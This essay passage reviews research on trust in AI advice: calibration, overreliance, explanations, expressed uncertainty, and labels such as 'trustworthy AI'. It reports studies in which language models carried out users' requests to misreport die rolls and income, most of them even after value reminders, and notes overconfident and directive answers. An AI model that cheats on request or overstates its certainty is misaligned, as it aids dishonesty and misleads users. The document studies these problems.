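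Noticing errors does not always lower trust. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 68% of the chatbot users had encountered a hallucination, a false statement that sounds plausible. Asked how such experiences had affected their trust, 49% of participants reported no change, 20% a minor fall and 31% a significant one. Some of those whose trust stayed the same may already have had an appropriate level of trust, since many described themselves as sceptical from the start. Others seem to have been using the system without the information they needed to judge it, and lost trust only when the survey showed them an example.

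Trust also goes wrong when people carry evidence from one domain into another. Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of tax questions and 60% of family questions, and a user asks it nine tax questions for every family question. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%. If she trusts it at that level on every question, her trust looks well calibrated on average, but it is 31.5 points too high for family questions and 3.5 too low for tax. In Lee and See's terms, her trust lacks functional specificity. Ibrahim and colleagues cite several studies in which people struggled to predict a model's performance in one area from its successes and failures in another.

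High workload is different because it can change reliance without changing trust. For this reason, Lee and See warn against treating reliance as a measure of trust. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people short of time or attention may accept a model's output unchecked. If the user is also arranging her mother's care, she might follow the assistant because she can't face thinking about the will tonight. Persuading her to trust it less would not give her more time, but advising her to postpone the decision might help.

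### When the user gains from the answer

Someone who stands to gain from an answer, as the user would from advice to keep quiet, has a motive to accept it whatever its merit. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines a related temptation. Participants gave a machine instructions rather than asking for its advice, but the experiments show how an intermediary can make it easier to do wrong for profit.

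In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, even if the report was false. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to let a machine report them.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
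| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

*Results from Köbis and colleagues.*

A second study with 801 people made delegation optional. About half delegated, and their results were very similar. Köbis and colleagues suggest that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong, because a person can ask for profit without spelling out a lie.

The explanation is plausible, but the design probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time. With three sets of example data, they would have been "honest" 33% of the time. The main findings also held for the size of the reported rolls, but someone who idly left the dial near the middle would have inflated those too. The researchers measured participants' moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so it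 remains an inference that participants felt less moral discomfort.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions in the die-roll task asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those written for humans and those written for machines. In a tax task, where the money went to the Red Cross, participants asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans 85.0%. The machines carried out requests for full cheating much more often than the humans did. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of these requests, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

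Newer models may refuse more often. Still, the human agents' refusals show that a go-between with a conscience can act as a check. The user's aunt, for example, may decline to help her justify staying silent. An assistant that readily takes the user's side removes that check, and the user may then mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.

### Feeling less responsible

A machine might also make people feel less answerable for what they do. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people dividing money between themselves and a recipient could choose to involve an AI in the decision. Those who did gave significantly less, and people who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Generous people were more likely to involve the AI than selfish ones. This counts against the explanation that stingier people were simply keener to use it, and fits the idea that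 people use the AI to ease their consciences.

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) studied military cadets playing drone operators, who had to decide whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. According to the preprint, the cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with an AI. But an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects, rose in the morally difficult situations. People may therefore disclaim responsibility for an act while still experiencing it as their own.

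Interviews after Venerina and colleagues' experiment suggest the opposite. People who had heard an AI give reasons described it as a guide or a hint and did not think they had given up control. One said "the authorship was mine". This is encouraging if they had weighed the reasons, but less so if the AI had changed their answers without their realising it.

Shifting responsibility to a machine may also fail to convince others. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked observers to divide responsibility between an adviser and a person who had followed selfish advice. Observers assigned slightly more responsibility to human advisers than to AI ones (37.8 against 35.7) and punished the decision-maker equally in both cases. If the user tells her brother that she kept the secret because the assistant recommended it, he probably won't be very sympathetic.

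### Explanations and accuracy

A remedy can reduce overreliance by making people more likely to reject any output, right or wrong, or reduce underreliance by making them more likely to accept any output. Researchers have to measure both errors to tell whether the remedy has improved people's judgement.

To test the effect of explanations, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether 16 used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive. An AI that was right 75% of the time gave its verdict on each car. Some participants also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, or both.

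| What participants saw | Underreliance | Overreliance | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 32% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Verdict with separate assessments | 28% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Verdict with explanation | 28% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Verdict with both | 23% | 65% | 66.9% |
| *Accepting every verdict* | *0%* | *100%* | *75%* |

*Calculated from the results of Mishra and colleagues. The last row is hypothetical.*

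Across all groups, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The explanations reduced underreliance, with no sign that people got better at spotting errors. People made more correct decisions mainly because they agreed more often with a system that was usually right. The same tendency would have made their decisions worse if the system had usually been wrong.

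The separate assessments also raised acceptance of right advice, but they had a clearer drawback: they cut rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Both effects occurred only when the two assessments agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had made the AI equally accurate whether they agreed or not. People evidently took agreement as confirmation. Seeing the assessments disagree made no difference to their decisions.

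The last row of the table shows that participants got fewer answers right by using their own judgement, because they overruled good advice about twice as often as bad. This is not a recommendation. For cars, the best policy might have been to trust the AI more, but we can't say the same about family secrets without knowing how often the assistant is right about them.

Moral explanations might also work differently from explanations about cars. A car buyer can compare the AI's reasoning with photographs and mileage, while a user seeking moral advice often has only the reasons to assess. The quality of those reasons therefore matters more, but Park and colleagues' participants often missed gaps in such reasoning.

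### Feedback and expressed uncertainty

Accuracy feedback has the largest measured effect, but it can increase misplaced trust as well as reduce it. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, it protected people from a chatbot with a bad record but made them more likely to give up a right answer to follow a chatbot with a good record. Even accurate knowledge of a source's past can therefore make people more likely to accept its next mistake. Feedback is also the hardest remedy to provide for moral advice.

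An assistant can say how sure it is without waiting for feedback. Whether this helps depends on which answers it doubts. Suppose the earlier assistant, with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, expresses doubt about 24 of the 100, and the user rejects those and accepts the rest.

- If the doubts cover 16 wrong answers and 8 right ones, her overreliance is 20%, her underreliance is 10%, and she ends with 88 right answers.
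- If the same number of doubts fall at random, her overreliance is 76%, her underreliance is 24%, and she ends with about 66.

An assistant that hedges everything is therefore no safer, and one that hedges at random is worse than one that never does.

Current models tend to be overconfident. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates the risk of overreliance by multiplying how often a model is overconfident by how often people rely on its confident answers. This risk averaged nearly 10% for GPT-4o and reached 40% for a small Llama model. Both models are old, and the study did not concern moral advice. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training, in which human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct.

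Dorsch and Deroy's proposal to report reliability assumes there are known answers to check a system against, so a percentage would mean little for a moral verdict. But the assistant can still give its uncertainty on each point separately. It might express near certainty about probate, mark the brother's reaction as hard to predict, and state that it cannot determine how much a promise to a mother should weigh. The user could then check the first point, think about the second and decide the third herself.

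### Sources and prompts to check

Sources help only if people open them. The survey on hallucinations cites research in which users trusted answers more when they came with references, even fabricated ones, and trusted them less after checking the references. Listing sources can therefore increase overreliance among people who never open them. In the case of the will, a source could settle the point about probate but not the question of what the user owes her brother.

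Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether making answers easy to check is enough to prevent misplaced trust. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded where they went. Some still trusted the chatbot too little and checked everything, wrongly assuming that the questions were too hard for it, while others trusted it too much and saw no need to check at all. Their existing attitudes to chatbots mattered more than anything about the answer itself. A warm style also made people agree more with the chatbot's wrong answers.

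Participants who consulted a second AI were more accurate, although those who searched the web were not. People chose for themselves whether to use a second AI, so this does not prove that it helped. *AI, Take the Wheel* also found that overreliance rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, and that when one AI confirmed a team's own mistake, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Two assistants trained on similar texts could easily share a moral blind spot.

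Designers can also make people pause before they accept an answer. Mishra and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, "cognitive forcing", which requires people to do some thinking of their own first, reduced overreliance but demanded more effort. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend gentler versions, such as an extra click or a disclaimer, but give no figures for their effect on overreliance or underreliance. A prompt to check everything would probably annoy people who already do so and increase their underreliance, so a prompt tied to one uncertain claim seems more promising.

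Changing how people think of language models may also help. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people a video of up to five minutes that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. In the second of two experiments, with 604 people, the machine video made participants less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. The participants were looking for facts, but the effect could carry over to moral advice, since a careful reader can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer.

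### Considerations instead of a verdict

An assistant could set out the considerations on each side instead of giving the user a verdict. This should reduce simple deference, but the evidence is indirect and partly unfavourable. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed a moral judgement after reading counterarguments from a language model. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so the effect may have little to do with AI. It does show that arguments can greatly change people's judgements, and users may find such steering harder to notice than an open recommendation.

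The car experiment gives another reason for caution. Participants who could see that two assessments conflicted made the same decisions as those who could not, so a balanced list may also leave people's decisions unchanged. Mishra and colleagues suggest telling users what a disagreement means for the advice. In the case of the will, the assistant could say that the answer depends on whether the user promised to keep the secret, and ask her what she said.

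The existing measures don't fit such answers well. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether someone has relied on a model if she accepts its argument but not its recommendation, or the reverse. Researchers could vary which considerations an assistant leaves out and see whether users notice. They would also need to count people who were right at first and became needlessly unsure, because those people relied too little on their own judgement.

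### What developers promise

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to encourage independent thinking, offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views. The company accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn programming. It does not want Claude to flatter people or foster dependence that isn't in their interest. It also accepts that people may trust a source they cannot check, as they trust a good doctor, if the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to its reliability. This last condition is almost the same as Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust.

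These are aims, and only a model's behaviour can show whether it meets them. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations from the month before Anthropic published the constitution, and found that Claude sometimes told users what to do about a relationship without asking what they valued. A later sample would show whether this has become rarer. Measuring how users' trust responds to Claude's mistakes would test the company's condition more directly.

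Experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that general principles may not be enough to keep models honest. The researchers condensed the values that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic profess into a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, and gave it to four models before they reported die rolls. Three of them still mostly cheated on request. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best. Similarly, telling a model to ask what the user promised before advising her on a secret might do more than a general commitment to her autonomy. However, developers cannot write such an instruction for every dilemma, so training on broader principles would have to help with the rest.

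### Labels such as "trustworthy AI"

Developers and regulators also try to influence trust through how they describe systems. The European Commission's guidelines on "trustworthy AI" call for systems that are lawful, ethical and robust, and treat trustworthiness as a condition for people to use AI at all. Everett and colleagues deny that engineers can program trust into a machine. They also observe that computer scientists often want people to trust AI so that more people will adopt it. Anyone with that aim has a reason to prefer whatever raises trust, whether or not it improves the system.

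A label can do this because it changes the user's impression without changing the model. Chen and colleagues' experiments show that a description can have this effect, although they tested videos rather than labels. People who watched the companion video credited language models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, than people who watched the other videos or none, even though the models were the same. Calling an assistant "trustworthy" might similarly lead a user to believe that it cares about her family, when the certifier had checked only its data protection.

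The objection does not apply to every label. Jacovi and colleagues accept that people can reasonably trust a system on the word of experts who have examined it, if the examination tests what the user is relying on. A label based on such an examination would support warranted trust, because a system that got worse would lose the label. To keep the user's trust specific as well, the label would have to name the contract. A tester could refute "Gives the same advice on family disputes whichever relative is asking", and that label would be more useful to the user with the will than the word "trustworthy".
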